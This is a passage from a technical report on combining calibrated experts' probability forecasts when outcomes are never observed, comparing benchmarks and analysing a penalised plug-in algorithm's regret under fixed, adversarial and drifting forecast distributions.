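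With no limit on how the experts' information is related, the aggregator can't do better than always forecasting 1/2. Suppose two experts each see one of two fair coin tosses, and the event occurs if the coins differ. Both experts always forecast 1/2. The omniscient expert sees both coins and has no loss, while the aggregator can't avoid a loss of 1/4. Arieli and colleagues prove that the limit of 1/4 remains even if a Bayesian who sees only the forecasts replaces the omniscient expert.

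The result for the coin example is the opposite under the robust max-min benchmark. There is only one profile, (1/2, 1/2), and calibration fixes its frequency at 1/2. A decision maker who acts on 1/2 in every round meets the benchmark exactly. The forecasts never contained the information in the coins, so missing that information doesn't count against the decision maker.

Arieli and colleagues get much smaller shortfalls by limiting how the experts' information can be related. Suppose one of two experts knows everything the other knows, but the aggregator doesn't know which. In the hardest case, the less informed expert says x or 1 − x equally often, with x below 1/2. When that expert says x, the other says either 0 or 1 − x, and the reverse case is symmetrical. If the aggregator sees x and 1 − x, either could be the better forecast, so the best answer is 1/2, which misses the better forecast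 by 1/2 − x. This happens with probability x/(1 − x), so the shortfall is (1/2 − x)² × x/(1 − x), which peaks at 0.0225 when x is about 0.191. A weighted average that gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 1 keeps the shortfall to at most 0.0225 in every case.

For two experts with independent signals, Arieli and colleagues proved the same lower limit of 0.0225 and found a method that achieves 0.0250. Guo, Hartline and colleagues reduced this to 0.0226 by numerically solving the problem as a game between the aggregator and nature. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a simple formula that does slightly better, at 0.022599, by adding the experts' log-odds with suitable weights.

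More independent experts make the problem harder. Suppose a quarter of a large group say 1/4 and the rest say 3/4. This pattern arises if the base rate is 0.5 and the event will occur, but also if the base rate is 0.7 and it won't. An aggregator who doesn't know the base rate can't tell these cases apart, though an omniscient expert can. As the number of experts grows, the smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee approaches 1/4 again.

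### What repetition adds

Chen and colleagues point out that the average of an expert's calibrated forecasts over many rounds reveals the base rate, which removes most of the difficulty in the restricted cases.

| How the experts' information is related | Smallest guaranteed shortfall, one set of forecasts | Same, if each expert's forecast frequencies are known |
|---|---|---|
| One of two experts knows all that the other knows | 0.0225 | 0 |
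| Two experts, independent given the outcome | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 0 |
| Very many experts, independent and equally informed | close to 0.25 | 0 |
| No restriction | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the frequencies show which expert is better informed, so the aggregator can follow that one. In the next two rows, the base rate is the only number missing from the Bayesian formula. These zeros depend on the omniscient expert being able to work with the outcome directly. Chen and colleagues also study experts whose signals concern a hidden condition, such as the state of the atmosphere, that only makes the event more or less likely. With independent signals, the frequencies are then no longer enough to eliminate the shortfall, and the smallest guaranteed shortfall is between 0.0225 and 0.0228.

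Guo, Li and Mu's benchmark uses each expert's separate frequencies and also how often the forecasts occur together. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies a decision maker without this joint information, who knows only how each source relates to the outcome. It proves that with two outcomes and two actions, this decision maker gets the best guarantee by using the best source and ignoring the rest.

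The rain example is consistent with this theorem, even though using both experts gives 70 correct decisions and either alone gives 60, because its record includes the joint frequencies of their forecasts. Expert 2 gives each forecast as often as Expert 1 does, so without the joint frequencies, Expert 2 might be repeating Expert 1, and no rule could guarantee more than 60. The joint record rules this out because the experts disagree on 60 of the 90 days.

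The record can also rule out independence. If the two experts' signals were independent given the outcome, they would both forecast 2/3 on about 12 of the 90 days, but they never do. Someone who applied the Bayesian formula anyway would put the chance of rain in the middle period at 24 percent instead of 0.

### The case for assuming the worst

The main argument for a worst-case criterion is that assumptions about how sources are related are easy to get wrong, and a decision maker who never sees outcomes can't use results to detect the error. An example from de Oliveira and colleagues shows how large the risk can be. In a group of patients, half have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Coughs occur in 90 percent of Covid cases and 50 percent of flu cases, and fevers in 50 percent of Covid cases and 90 percent of flu cases. Nobody has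 studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

Treating everyone with a cough is worth 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. If the symptoms were independent given the disease, the best rule would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, which would be worth 8.75. But if the symptoms are related in the least favourable way, that rule is worth only 7.5. Compared with treating everyone with a cough, it therefore gains 0.25 if the symptoms are independent and can lose 1 if they are not.

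De Oliveira and colleagues argue that choosing a rule against the worst case is most natural for guidelines that an organisation sets once and applies to many people. They also use it to explain why people ignore free information even when the stakes are high. If people ignored information because it takes effort to process, they should use more of it as the stakes rise. Under worst-case reasoning, however, multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which rule is best.

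### The case against

A worst case may be very unlikely, and guarding against it can lower the payoff in other cases. In the 42-round example, the Bayesian rule beats the robust rule whenever k is below 1.25. A decision maker with good reason to think the signals are nearly independent might sensibly accept the small risk of the worst case in return for the extra payoff of 1.

A guarantee of a high payoff also does not account for missed gains. An alternative is to measure how far each rule falls short of the best response to the true counts, which is closer to the criterion of Arieli and colleagues. The next table applies both criteria to the 42-round example, where the rules differ only in how often they use action 2 at the profile (2/3, 1/6).

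| Probability of action 2 at (2/3, 1/6) | Payoff if k = 0 | If k = 1 | If k = 3 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian rule) | 74 | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| 0 (robust rule) | 69 | 69 | 69 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| Best response to the true counts | 74 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The robust rule has the highest worst-case payoff. Choosing action 2 a third of the time has the smallest possible worst-case shortfall and earns slightly more than the robust rule if the Bayesian is right, but its worst-case payoff is 2.3 lower. Which criterion is better depends on whether a low total or a missed opportunity would do more harm.

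For a single set of forecasts, there is a stronger reason to prefer the shortfall. If the experts might know nothing and the base rate might be 1/2, every method has a worst-case loss of at least 1/4, and always forecasting 1/2 achieves that bound. A criterion based on the loss alone therefore gives no reason to listen to experts. Guo, Hartline and colleagues compared three criteria numerically for two experts with independent signals: the loss itself, its ratio to the omniscient expert's loss, and the shortfall. The method that minimised the worst shortfall performed best over a wide range of situations, while the methods produced by the other two criteria suited only a few.

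This objection is weaker against the robust max-min benchmark. How often a calibrated expert gives each forecast determines how informative that expert is, so the worst case can include an expert who knows nothing only if that expert's forecasts never vary.

De Oliveira and colleagues review two more technical objections that economists have raised to max-min criteria. The first is that a guarantee may fall sharply if the set of possible cases is slightly wrong. That can't happen in their model, where payoffs change continuously with how the sources are related. The second is that many rules may share the same best guarantee but perform very differently in ordinary conditions. One proposed remedy is to choose, among these rules, the one that does best under the decision maker's best guess.

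### Choosing a yardstick

The best-single-expert benchmark suits a decision maker who must follow one source, or who has separate records for each source but no joint record. In practice, combinations can beat it. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker language models could together match the most accurate model in their group, using 70 models that had answered ForecastBench questions. With weights fitted to past outcomes, 315 of 1,121 pairs (28 percent) matched it, and 11 of the 16 groups contained at least one such pair. With equal weights, only 70 pairs (6 percent) did. Most of the gain therefore came from weights that a decision maker without outcomes couldn't have fitted.

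The robust max-min benchmark best fits the problem in this report, where decisions are repeated, outcomes are hidden, several experts have credible calibration, and the frequencies of forecast profiles are known or learnable. Any higher benchmark would penalize the decision maker for lacking information that neither the forecasts nor calibration could supply. The max-min benchmark assumes honest experts, so it doesn't cover aggregation when some of them are hostile.

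The Bayesian and omniscient benchmarks are more useful for measuring the value of the missing information. In the 42-round example, learning that the signals are independent would be worth 1 per 42 rounds. In the coin example, having the experts reveal what they saw would remove the whole loss of 1/4. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) study this option in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*. They note that no way of combining forecasts can guarantee a better result than following a randomly chosen expert, even under natural assumptions. If the aggregator can ask the experts further structured questions, the error falls in proportion to the number of questions, and with complex enough questions it disappears.

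None of these benchmarks suits someone who publishes one combined forecast for many users, because the robust rule depends on a particular user's payoffs. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, instead look for a combined forecast that is calibrated in every case consistent with the experts' calibration. They use the same kind of linear equations, but a group of rounds can receive a forecast only if the equations determine its event frequency. In the rain example, this gives forecasts of 2/3, 0 and 2/3, which every user can act on. In the 42-round example, it gives only the experts' own forecasts, random mixtures of the two, or coarser versions of them. Tang and Zhang show that a computer can find the best such forecast efficiently if the forecast may be random. If it must be deterministic, even deciding whether two experts' forecasts can improve on the base rate is NP-hard,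 so no known method solves every case efficiently.

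## How can a rule learn from the forecasts alone?

A rule that never sees outcomes can still learn how often each forecast profile occurs. Those frequencies are the only unknown in the robust max-min benchmark, the payoff that calibration alone can guarantee. They determine how many events each expert's calibration requires and how much each profile counts towards the total payoff. Guo and colleagues estimate them from past rounds and re-solve the worst-case problem each round, treating the estimates as exact. If the profiles are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the experts are exactly calibrated, the rule's regret grows no faster than √T.

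A rule has nothing to learn from the forecasts of a single calibrated expert, because best response is optimal however often each forecast occurs. When there are two calibrated experts, the right action can depend on how often each pair of forecasts occurs. In the earlier rain example, the true chance of rain was 0 when both experts said 1/3. If the two experts always agreed, that chance would be 1/3, and a grower whose threshold for protecting the orchard is 0.1 should protect it.

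A rule could learn more if it also saw outcomes. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) studies an aggregator who sees the outcome after each round and tries to match a Bayesian who knows all the experts' evidence. In many cases the aggregator can learn from the outcomes how much weight each expert deserves. But suppose there are three independent signals, each right three times in four, and the base rate is 1/2. Expert 1 sees the first two signals and Expert 2 sees the last two. When the middle signal contradicts the others, both experts forecast 1/2, but the chance given all three signals is either 1/4 or 3/4, and even an aggregator who knew every parameter couldn't tell which from the forecasts.

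### The algorithm line by line

The plug-in robust aggregation algorithm needs each expert's possible forecasts, the payoff table and a penalty size γ before the first round. It doesn't need the horizon T.

1. Set the estimated frequency P̂(e) of every profile e to 0.
2. At the start of each round, before the new forecasts arrive, find the decision rule x that solves

   max over x, min over ρ, of Σ P̂(e) × [ρ(e) u(x(e), 1) + (1 − ρ(e)) u(x(e), 0)] + γ × violation.

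As before, ρ(e) is the event's frequency at profile e, but it can now take any value from 0 to 1. The violation is the sum of |Σ P̂(e) (ρ(e) − v)| over every expert and every forecast value v, where the inner sum covers the profiles in which that expert forecasts v. The rule then reads the new forecasts and draws an action from the mix that x assigns to their profile. Finally, it updates the estimated profile frequencies P̂. In round t, it multiplies every estimate by (t − 1)/t, then adds 1/t to the estimate for the profile that just occurred.

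None of these steps use outcomes or payoffs. The violation term increases the total for miscalibrated patterns, and the inner step minimizes that total, so it is less likely to select those patterns as worst cases.

In the first round every estimate is 0, so all rules score the same and a tie-breaking rule determines the choice. The same happens at any profile that has not yet occurred. Guo and colleagues require only that the tie-breaking rule be deterministic and fixed in advance.

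### Why calibration can't be a hard constraint

When the record is short, there may be no sequence of outcomes that makes every expert calibrated. For example, if one expert forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain on the first day and another forecasts 2/3, then for both to be calibrated on that day's record, the fraction of rainy days would have to equal both 1/3 and 2/3.

A longer record doesn't make exact calibration more likely. In the rain example, exact calibration requires the profiles (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3) to occur equally often, and (1/3, 1/3) to occur at least as often as either. If each profile has a probability of 1/3, the chance of meeting both conditions is about 6 percent for a 30-day record and below 1 percent for a 3,000-day record. As the record grows, the difference between the first two profiles' counts shrinks as a share of the record, but the counts are less likely to be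 exactly equal.

*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* gives a complete test of whether two experts' forecasts are consistent with both being calibrated, which it credits to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera. Any set of Expert 1's forecasts picks out a set of rounds, as does any set of Expert 2's, and calibration implies a number of events for each set of rounds. The first number can exceed the second by at most the number of rounds that are in the first set but not the second, and vice versa. For example, if two calibrated experts each say 0.9 in half the rounds and 0.1 in the rest, they must agree in at least 80 percent of rounds. If their true rate of agreement is exactly 80 percent, roughly half of all long records will show a lower rate by chance.

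Economists face a similar problem when they test whether a system of linear constraints has a solution but have to estimate its coefficients. Goff and Mbakop (2025), in *Testing the Solvability of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, explain that the behaviour of the natural test statistics can shift abruptly with small changes in the underlying distribution, so the standard bootstrap generally fails.

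Penalizing each rain pattern by how badly it violates calibration avoids the abrupt change. Suppose a 30-day record has 12 days of (1/3, 2/3), 9 of (1/3, 1/3) and 9 of (2/3, 1/3). Expert 1's forecasts imply 13 rainy days and Expert 2's imply 14, so no pattern satisfies both. With γ = 4 and a payoff of 1 for each correct decision, the worst case has 7, 0 and 6 rainy days at the three profiles and misses one calibration condition by one day. The best reply prepares at the first and third profiles but not at the second, as the benchmark does.

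### How large the penalty must be

If γ is too small, the rule guards against patterns that calibration rules out. In the grower example, protection costs 0.1 when costs are measured as a fraction of the loss from an unprotected frost. With a single forecast of 0.02 and γ = 0.5, assuming frost every night lowers the payoff from leaving the orchard unprotected by more than the penalty adds, so the algorithm protects half the time. In the original units this costs 6 per night, compared with 2 for best response. When γ is at least 1, the algorithm leaves the orchard unprotected at this forecast.

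With several experts, the linear program for the benchmark has a dual variable for each forecast value, and the penalised problem is the same program with every dual variable kept between −γ and γ. The penalty is therefore large enough for a given rule if suitable dual variables for that rule lie in this range. In the 42-round example, where the best rule's dual variables were 3, −1 and 0, γ = 3 is enough for every rule. In the rain example, γ = 1.5 is enough.

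Guo and colleagues prove that γ ≥ 4UH is sufficient in general, where payoffs lie between −U and U and H is a Hoffman constant. Alan Hoffman showed in 1952 that the distance from a point that nearly satisfies a system of linear inequalities to one that fully satisfies it is at most H times the total violation. H depends only on the system's coefficients, so it doesn't change with the horizon or the profile frequencies, and the same γ works for all of them.

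H is hard to compute. Peña, Vera and Zuluaga (2019), in *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints*, call even approximating it "notoriously difficult". A well-known formula takes a maximum over subsets of the constraints, but searching all of them is practical only for very small systems. Checking only a few subsets doesn't give the decision maker the upper bound they need, because the result is a lower bound on H.

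The condition can also require a much larger γ than necessary. In the rain example, removing one rainy day from each outer period and adding one to the middle period changes three counts by 1, but only two calibration conditions fail, each by 1. So H is at least 3/2, and with U = 1 the condition requires γ to be at least 6, four times what the prices require.

### The regret bound and its proof

Suppose there are n experts, m possible profiles and a calibration error of up to ε at each forecast value. If γ is large enough, the regret against the robust max-min benchmark is at most

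4(U + nγ)√((m − 1)T) + 2(U + nγ) + 2nγεT,

which is of order (U + nγ)√(mT) + nγεT. The theorem assumes that profiles are independent draws from a fixed distribution P, and that at least one outcome pattern is consistent with calibration under P. The outcomes themselves needn't be random. Regret here is the benchmark minus the rule's expected payoff under the least favourable consistent pattern, and the benchmark uses the true frequencies P instead of those in the realised record.

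Let W(x) be rule x's worst-case payoff per round under P, and let V be the highest W(x) that any rule achieves. The proof has four steps.

1. Split the regret into rounds. The algorithm chooses its rule for a round using earlier profiles only. Because the new profile is an independent draw from P, the rule's expected payoff in that round is its average payoff under P. A single outcome pattern has to serve as the worst case for the whole horizon, which can't hurt more than a separate worst case in each round. The regret is therefore at most the sum of V − W(x) over the rounds. The value that the algorithm calculates from its estimates lies in the middle of a two-part comparison: V with that value, and that value with W(x).
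2. Replace the constraint with the penalty. Take a pattern that violates calibration by a total of s. By Hoffman's lemma, there is a permitted pattern within a distance of 2H(s + nε), and moving to it changes the payoff by at most 4UH(s + nε). If γ ≥ 4UH, the penalty γs covers the part due to s, and at most nγε remains. This replacement happens twice per round, which gives the term 2nγεT.
3. Bound the effect of wrong frequencies. Let D be the sum of |P̂(e) − P(e)| over all profiles. Using P̂ instead of P changes the average payoff by at most UD. It changes the violations by at most D per expert, because each profile contains one forecast from each. The penalised value therefore changes by at most (U + nγ)D. With hard constraints there would be no such bound, since a tiny change in the frequencies could leave no permitted pattern at all.
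4. Bound the estimation error. After k independent draws from P, the variance of each estimated frequency is P(e)(1 − P(e))/k, and the expected value of D is at most √((m − 1)/k). Summing over the rounds gives at most 2√((m − 1)T), plus 1 for the first round, when there are no data. Each round needs two comparisons, so the total doubles.

The first and last steps require the draws to be independent and from one distribution. Without that assumption, no rule can keep its regret sublinear on every sequence of profiles. The middle two steps hold for any frequencies. A better estimator wouldn't improve the order of the bound, because √(m/k) is the best possible worst-case rate for estimating m frequencies from k draws (*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, 2020). Improving it would take an approach that doesn't rely on estimating every frequency accurately, and Guo and colleagues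 leave open whether a better bound exists.

### How many rounds the bound requires

If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and two experts have three possible forecasts each, then U = 1, n = 2 and m = 9. With γ = 4, U + nγ = 9 and the main term is 4 × 9 × √(8T), or about 102√T.

| Rounds | Main term per round | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.22 | 3.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
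| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The main term falls below 0.1 after about 1.04 million rounds. It exceeds 2, the largest regret possible with these payoffs, for about the first 2,600 rounds, so the theorem does not limit regret during that period. With outcome feedback and two actions, the bound for one copy of Hedge per profile reaches 0.1 after about 5,000 rounds, even though it measures regret against a stronger benchmark.

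Using a penalty of 4 also assumes small prices, as in the two examples. With nine profiles, H is at least 2.5, as shown by a chain of five that works like the three in the rain example. The general condition then requires γ to be at least 10, and the main term takes 5.6 million rounds to fall below 0.1. Adding experts increases the number of rounds far more, to over 100 billion for the five who round to the nearest 10 percent, even with γ = 4.

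These are upper bounds, and the algorithm can find the right rule much sooner, because an estimation error matters only if it changes the action. In the rain example with γ = 4, the algorithm picks the benchmark's action at all three profiles whenever the most common profile has occurred fewer than twice as often as the rarest. If the profiles are equally likely, this condition holds after 180 rounds with probability above 99 percent. The theorem's bound at that point is 4.7 per round, although no decision can earn more than 1.

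The structure of the linear program explains the difference. The frequencies appear only in its objective, so the set of possible solutions stays the same from round to round, and one of its finitely many corners is always optimal. New data can only change which corner that is. The objective is also an average, over past rounds, of a score that depends on each round's profile. For problems of this type, Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello's *On Rate of Convergence of Optimal Solutions of Monte Carlo Approximations* proves that, under mild conditions, the solution from a random sample is exactly optimal with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

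So if the forecasts are exactly calibrated and γ is large enough, the total expected regret eventually levels off for any given P. The level depends on how close P is to a point where the best rule changes. Near such a point the algorithm can take a very long time to settle, and the √T bound has to hold in those cases too.

### The price of approximate calibration

The term 2nγεT grows in proportion to T, so more data doesn't reduce its contribution per round. With two experts, γ = 4 and ε = 0.01, it adds 0.16 per round.

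This regret can occur even with a single forecaster. Suppose the forecast is 0.095 every night, with a calibration error of up to 0.01. The true frequency of frost could be as high as 0.105, so leaving the orchard unprotected could cost an average of 10.5 per night. Protecting it costs 10, which is the best guarantee available. From the second night on, the algorithm has the exact profile frequencies. But it penalizes any departure from 0.095 as a violation, so it calculates a cost of 9.5 without protection and leaves the orchard exposed. Its regret stays at 0.5 per night indefinitely. The theorem's bound is 2 per night here, because γ has to be 100 when a frost costs 100.

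A grower who knew ε could apply the penalty only to violations larger than ε, and the modified algorithm would protect. This would remove the regret but not recover the information lost to calibration error. The guaranteed cost is 10 with an error of 0.01, up from 9.5 with exact calibration.

The extra regret per round from forecast error disappears in the long run only if the forecasters improve as T grows. If ε falls as 1/√T, total regret stays of order √T. Guo and colleagues note that forecasting algorithms achieve a cumulative error of order √T under several standard definitions, but a small cumulative error doesn't guarantee a small ε. For example, a forecast value that occurs in only 100 of a million rounds could be wrong by 0.5, which would add just 50 to the cumulative error but make ε at least 0.5.

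By the lower bound given earlier, no forecaster can keep its total ordinary calibration error to order √T on every sequence. If both experts' errors reached 10,000 over a million rounds, the limit under Hart's guarantee, ε would be at least 0.01. With γ = 4, miscalibration would then add at least 0.16 per round to the bound, more than the 0.10 from estimating the nine frequencies.

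## What happens when forecasts come in a hostile order or drift?

A rule can learn from forecasts alone when each forecast profile is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. If profiles can arrive in any order, no rule can guarantee sublinear regret against the robust max-min benchmark, even when every expert is exactly calibrated over the whole horizon. Slow drift does less harm, provided the experts stay calibrated as conditions change.

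### Two sequences that start the same way

Guo and colleagues prove the impossibility with the earlier matching game, in which picking the actual outcome (0 or 1) earns 1. Two calibrated experts can each forecast 0, 1/2 or 1. The proof compares a low sequence of forecasts with a high one. With T = 300, they look like this:

| Rounds | Low: forecasts | Low: events | High: forecasts | High: events |
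|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | (1/2, 1/2) | 100 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| 101–200 | (1/2, 0) | 0 | (1/2, 1) | 100 |
| 201–300 | (0, 1/2) | 0 | (1, 1/2) | 100 |

Calibration determines how many events occur in each third. In the low sequence, Expert 2 forecasts 0 in the middle third and Expert 1 forecasts 0 in the last third, so the event never occurs in those 200 rounds. Expert 1 forecasts 1/2 in the first 200 rounds, so 100 events must occur there, all of them in the first third. In the high sequence, the event occurs in each of the last 200 rounds. The middle third therefore contains all 100 events needed to calibrate Expert 1's forecasts of 1/2, and the first third contains none. Expert 2's forecasts of 1/2 lead to the same numbers.

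Calibration therefore determines every outcome, and the benchmark earns 300 in both sequences. In the first third, the benchmark always picks 1 in the low sequence and 0 in the high one.

In both sequences, the decision maker sees the same pair of forecasts in each of the first 100 rounds. As in the earlier proof with two worlds that look the same, a rule that picks 1 with probability q in one of these rounds falls short of the benchmark by 1 − q in the low sequence and by q in the high one. The two regrets therefore sum to 100 over these rounds, so at least one is 50 or more. Later rounds can't reduce either regret, because the benchmark earns the maximum in each of them. For general T, the first third has T/3 rounds, so every rule has a regret of at least T/6 in one of the two sequences.

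Tossing a coin for the first 100 rounds and then following whichever expert forecasts 0 or 1 gives a regret of exactly 50 in both sequences, so the bound is tight for this pair. During the first third, the plug-in algorithm has only one profile in its record, so the two actions tie and its fixed tie-breaking rule decides. If that rule picks 1, the regret from these rounds is close to 0 in the low sequence and close to 100 in the high one.

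The coin tosser still earns 250, while anyone using only one expert's forecasts could earn at most 200. The hostile order makes it impossible to learn in time what the two experts' forecasts imply together.

### Calibrated over the whole period, but not within it

The same 300 rounds in random order would cause almost no regret. Someone who knew they faced one of these two sequences could tell which from the first profile other than (1/2, 1/2). On average, only about half a round of (1/2, 1/2) would come before that profile, so tossing a coin until then would give an expected regret of about 0.25 instead of 50.

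Reordering the rounds doesn't change the benchmark, so a decision maker who knew in advance how often each profile would occur could follow the benchmark's rule and ignore the order.

The failure occurs because the experts are calibrated over all 300 rounds but not within each third. In the low sequence, both forecast 1/2 for 100 rounds in which the event always occurs. Each later offsets this error by forecasting 1/2 for 100 rounds in which it never occurs. What a forecast of 1/2 implies in round 1 therefore depends on the experts' forecasts in round 250. Frequent change isn't the cause, since the profiles change at only two points. The event's probability changes only once, so W, the number of stable segments that Liu and colleagues count, is 2.

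If both experts had to be calibrated within each third, neither sequence could occur. In the middle third of the low sequence, Expert 1 would be calibrated only if 50 events occurred, and Expert 2 only if none did. In the first third, both experts would be calibrated only if 50 events occurred, so either action would earn 50 and neither would cause regret.

Milder failures of calibration cause proportionally smaller losses. Suppose the shared opening lasts 200 rounds and the two later parts last 50 each. In the low sequence, Expert 1 now forecasts 1/2 in 250 rounds, and all 125 of the required events fall in the opening, which is 25 more than forecast for those rounds. In the high sequence, the opening has 25 fewer events than forecast. By the same argument as before, regret is at least 25 in one of the sequences. In every version of this example, the minimum regret equals the number of events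 by which the experts' forecasts for the opening are off, which was 50 in the original version.

A competent forecaster who sees outcomes shouldn't be off by that much. Hart's guarantee limits the expected calibration error over 100 rounds to about 22. A forecaster whose running error is always small also has a small error within any period, because the error over rounds 101 to 200 is the error after 200 rounds minus the error after 100. If the running error at a given forecast never exceeds 10 events, the error within any period is at most 20. So it can be reasonable to expect forecasters who keep correcting themselves to be calibrated within long periods, but a guarantee that applies only at the end of the horizon does not ensure this.

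### Staying with one expert

One guarantee holds for any order of forecasts. If the decision maker chooses an exactly calibrated expert before the first round, along with a fixed action for each of that expert's possible forecasts, the total payoff depends only on how many times each forecast occurs. The orchard's trigger had this property, so it cost 3,700 in every order.

A decision maker who switches actions midway loses this protection. Suppose an expert forecasts 0.6 in 100 rounds of the matching game, so that 60 events must occur. Picking 1 every time earns 60 regardless of the order of events. Now suppose the decision maker picks 1 for the first 50 rounds and 0 for the rest. If all 60 events come at the end, the first half contains 10 events and earns 10, and the second half earns nothing because the event occurs in every round. If all the events come at the start, the same switch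 earns 50 + 40 = 90.

Switching between experts has the same weakness. In the low sequence, suppose the decision maker responds to a forecast of 1/2 by picking 1 when following Expert 1 and 0 when following Expert 2. Both are best responses, since the actions tie there. Following either expert throughout earns 200. Following Expert 2 for the first 100 rounds and Expert 1 afterwards earns 100, while following Expert 1 first and then Expert 2 earns 300. A decision maker who never sees outcomes cannot tell during the first third which switch will earn more.

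Committing to one expert protects only against a bad order. The decision maker has to choose before seeing most of the forecasts, and may choose the less informative expert. An expert who distinguishes well between risky and safe nights in the first season might announce the base rate every night after that. In the orchard example, following the less informative expert meant paying 6,700 instead of 3,700.

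### A sliding window for slow drift

Guo and colleagues leave drifting forecasts as an open problem, but their lemmas are enough to derive a bound for one version of it. The derivation below is not in their paper. It runs the plug-in algorithm on only the last w profiles, so that old data drop out.

Let P_t be the distribution of profiles in round t. The change from one round to the next is the sum of the absolute changes in all the profiles' probabilities, and V is the total of these changes over the horizon. (A complete switch from one profile to another adds 2 to V.) The derivation assumes that the profiles are drawn independently, each from its own P_t. It also assumes that the experts are calibrated in each round, meaning that the round's event frequencies satisfy all the experts' calibration conditions under P_t to within ε.

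The benchmark also changes from round to round, because it is the robust max-min payoff for the current distribution. Matching it may therefore require a different rule in each round. It is at least as high as the payoff that any one fixed rule could guarantee.

1. Bound the regret in one round. Guo and colleagues' continuity lemma, the third step of their proof for a fixed distribution, holds for any profile frequencies. The regret in a round is therefore still at most 2(U + nγ)D + 2nγε, where D is now the distance between the window's estimate and the current P_t. The same γ works in every round.
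2. Separate chance from drift. The window's estimate differs by chance from the average distribution over the window. With m possible profiles, this difference has an expected size of at most √((m − 1)/w). The average distribution differs from P_t only because of drift.
3. Add up the drift. When the distribution changes, the whole window is out of date in the next estimate, and the outdated share then falls by 1/w per round until it reaches zero. The shares sum to (w + 1)/2, so drift adds at most V(w + 1)/2 to the total of the D's.
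4. Choose the window. Apart from a smaller term for the early rounds, when the window isn't yet full, the total regret is at most

   2(U + nγ) × [T√((m − 1)/w) + V(w + 1)/2] + 2nγεT.

A longer window reduces the first term in the brackets and increases the second. The best length is about (m − 1)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about

3(U + nγ)(m − 1)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) V^(1/3) + 2nγεT.

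With exact calibration, regret is of order T^(2/3) V^(1/3), which is sublinear as long as V grows more slowly than T. If the calculated window is longer than the record, the rule should use the whole record, as it would for a fixed distribution.

The constants are large. In the earlier example, with two experts, three possible forecasts each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and γ = 4, the main term is 54 × T^(2/3) V^(1/3). With V = 1 and a million rounds, the best window is 20,000 rounds and the bound is 0.54 per round, compared with 0.10 for a fixed distribution. If V stayed at 1, the bound would take about 157 million rounds to fall to 0.10.

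The low sequence shows why calibration over the whole horizon isn't enough. Its profile distribution switches completely twice, so V is only 4. The derivation still doesn't apply, because no event frequency in the middle third satisfies both experts' conditions, which leaves the moving benchmark undefined there. If calibration over the whole horizon were enough, the derivation would give sublinear regret on both the low and high sequences, which the T/6 bound rules out.

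### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

A decision maker rarely knows V in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives a method for choosing the window from the data. The method tries windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and compares each estimate with those from shorter windows. If two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the distribution has changed and the method stops lengthening the window. The resulting error is nearly as small as if the decision maker had known the drift.

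Mazzetto's method also doesn't require knowing how many values can occur. Its error depends on how widely the probability is spread across values, so it can learn quickly when a few values account for most rounds. This could help when there are many experts, because most of their possible profiles may be very rare.

If the distribution over k values changes by at most Δ per round, the smallest error any method can guarantee is of order (kΔ)^(1/3). Setting Δ to V/T and summing over T rounds gives the same T^(2/3) V^(1/3) rate as the derivation above. As with a fixed distribution, a better estimator wouldn't improve this rate.

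Averaging over a window works best when the recent past is roughly constant. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses wavelets to split a record into components at different time scales, then discards those small enough to be noise. This method can follow a steady trend more closely than a moving average, which would need a short, noisy window to keep up.

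All these methods need only the profiles, so they work with forecast-only feedback. But like the grower with a single forecaster, they can't detect a change in how often the event follows a given forecast.

Guo and colleagues suggest that future work might allow the distribution to change over time to a limited degree, or allow adversarial noise in the profiles. The sliding window addresses only change over time, and it requires calibration in each period. It remains open whether a weaker form of calibration would be enough, and whether T^(2/3) V^(1/3) is the best possible regret.

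### When only the frequency of outcomes changes

Machine-learning researchers have shown that it is sometimes possible to track changes in how common each outcome is without seeing the outcomes. They assume label shift, in which these frequencies change but the distribution of observations for each outcome stays the same.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, and for several months it flags about 0.1 percent of patients. In January, it flags 5 percent. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, the program's error rates haven't changed, and the rise must come from more cases. The share of patients who have pneumonia may be well above 5 percent. If the program detects half of all cases,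 the earlier figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 percent, and the January figure implies that about 10 percent of patients have pneumonia.

The calculation is easier to follow with a frost alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds before 90 percent of frosty nights and 20 percent of mild ones, and that this season it has sounded on 34 percent of nights. If x is the share of frosty nights, then

0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.34,

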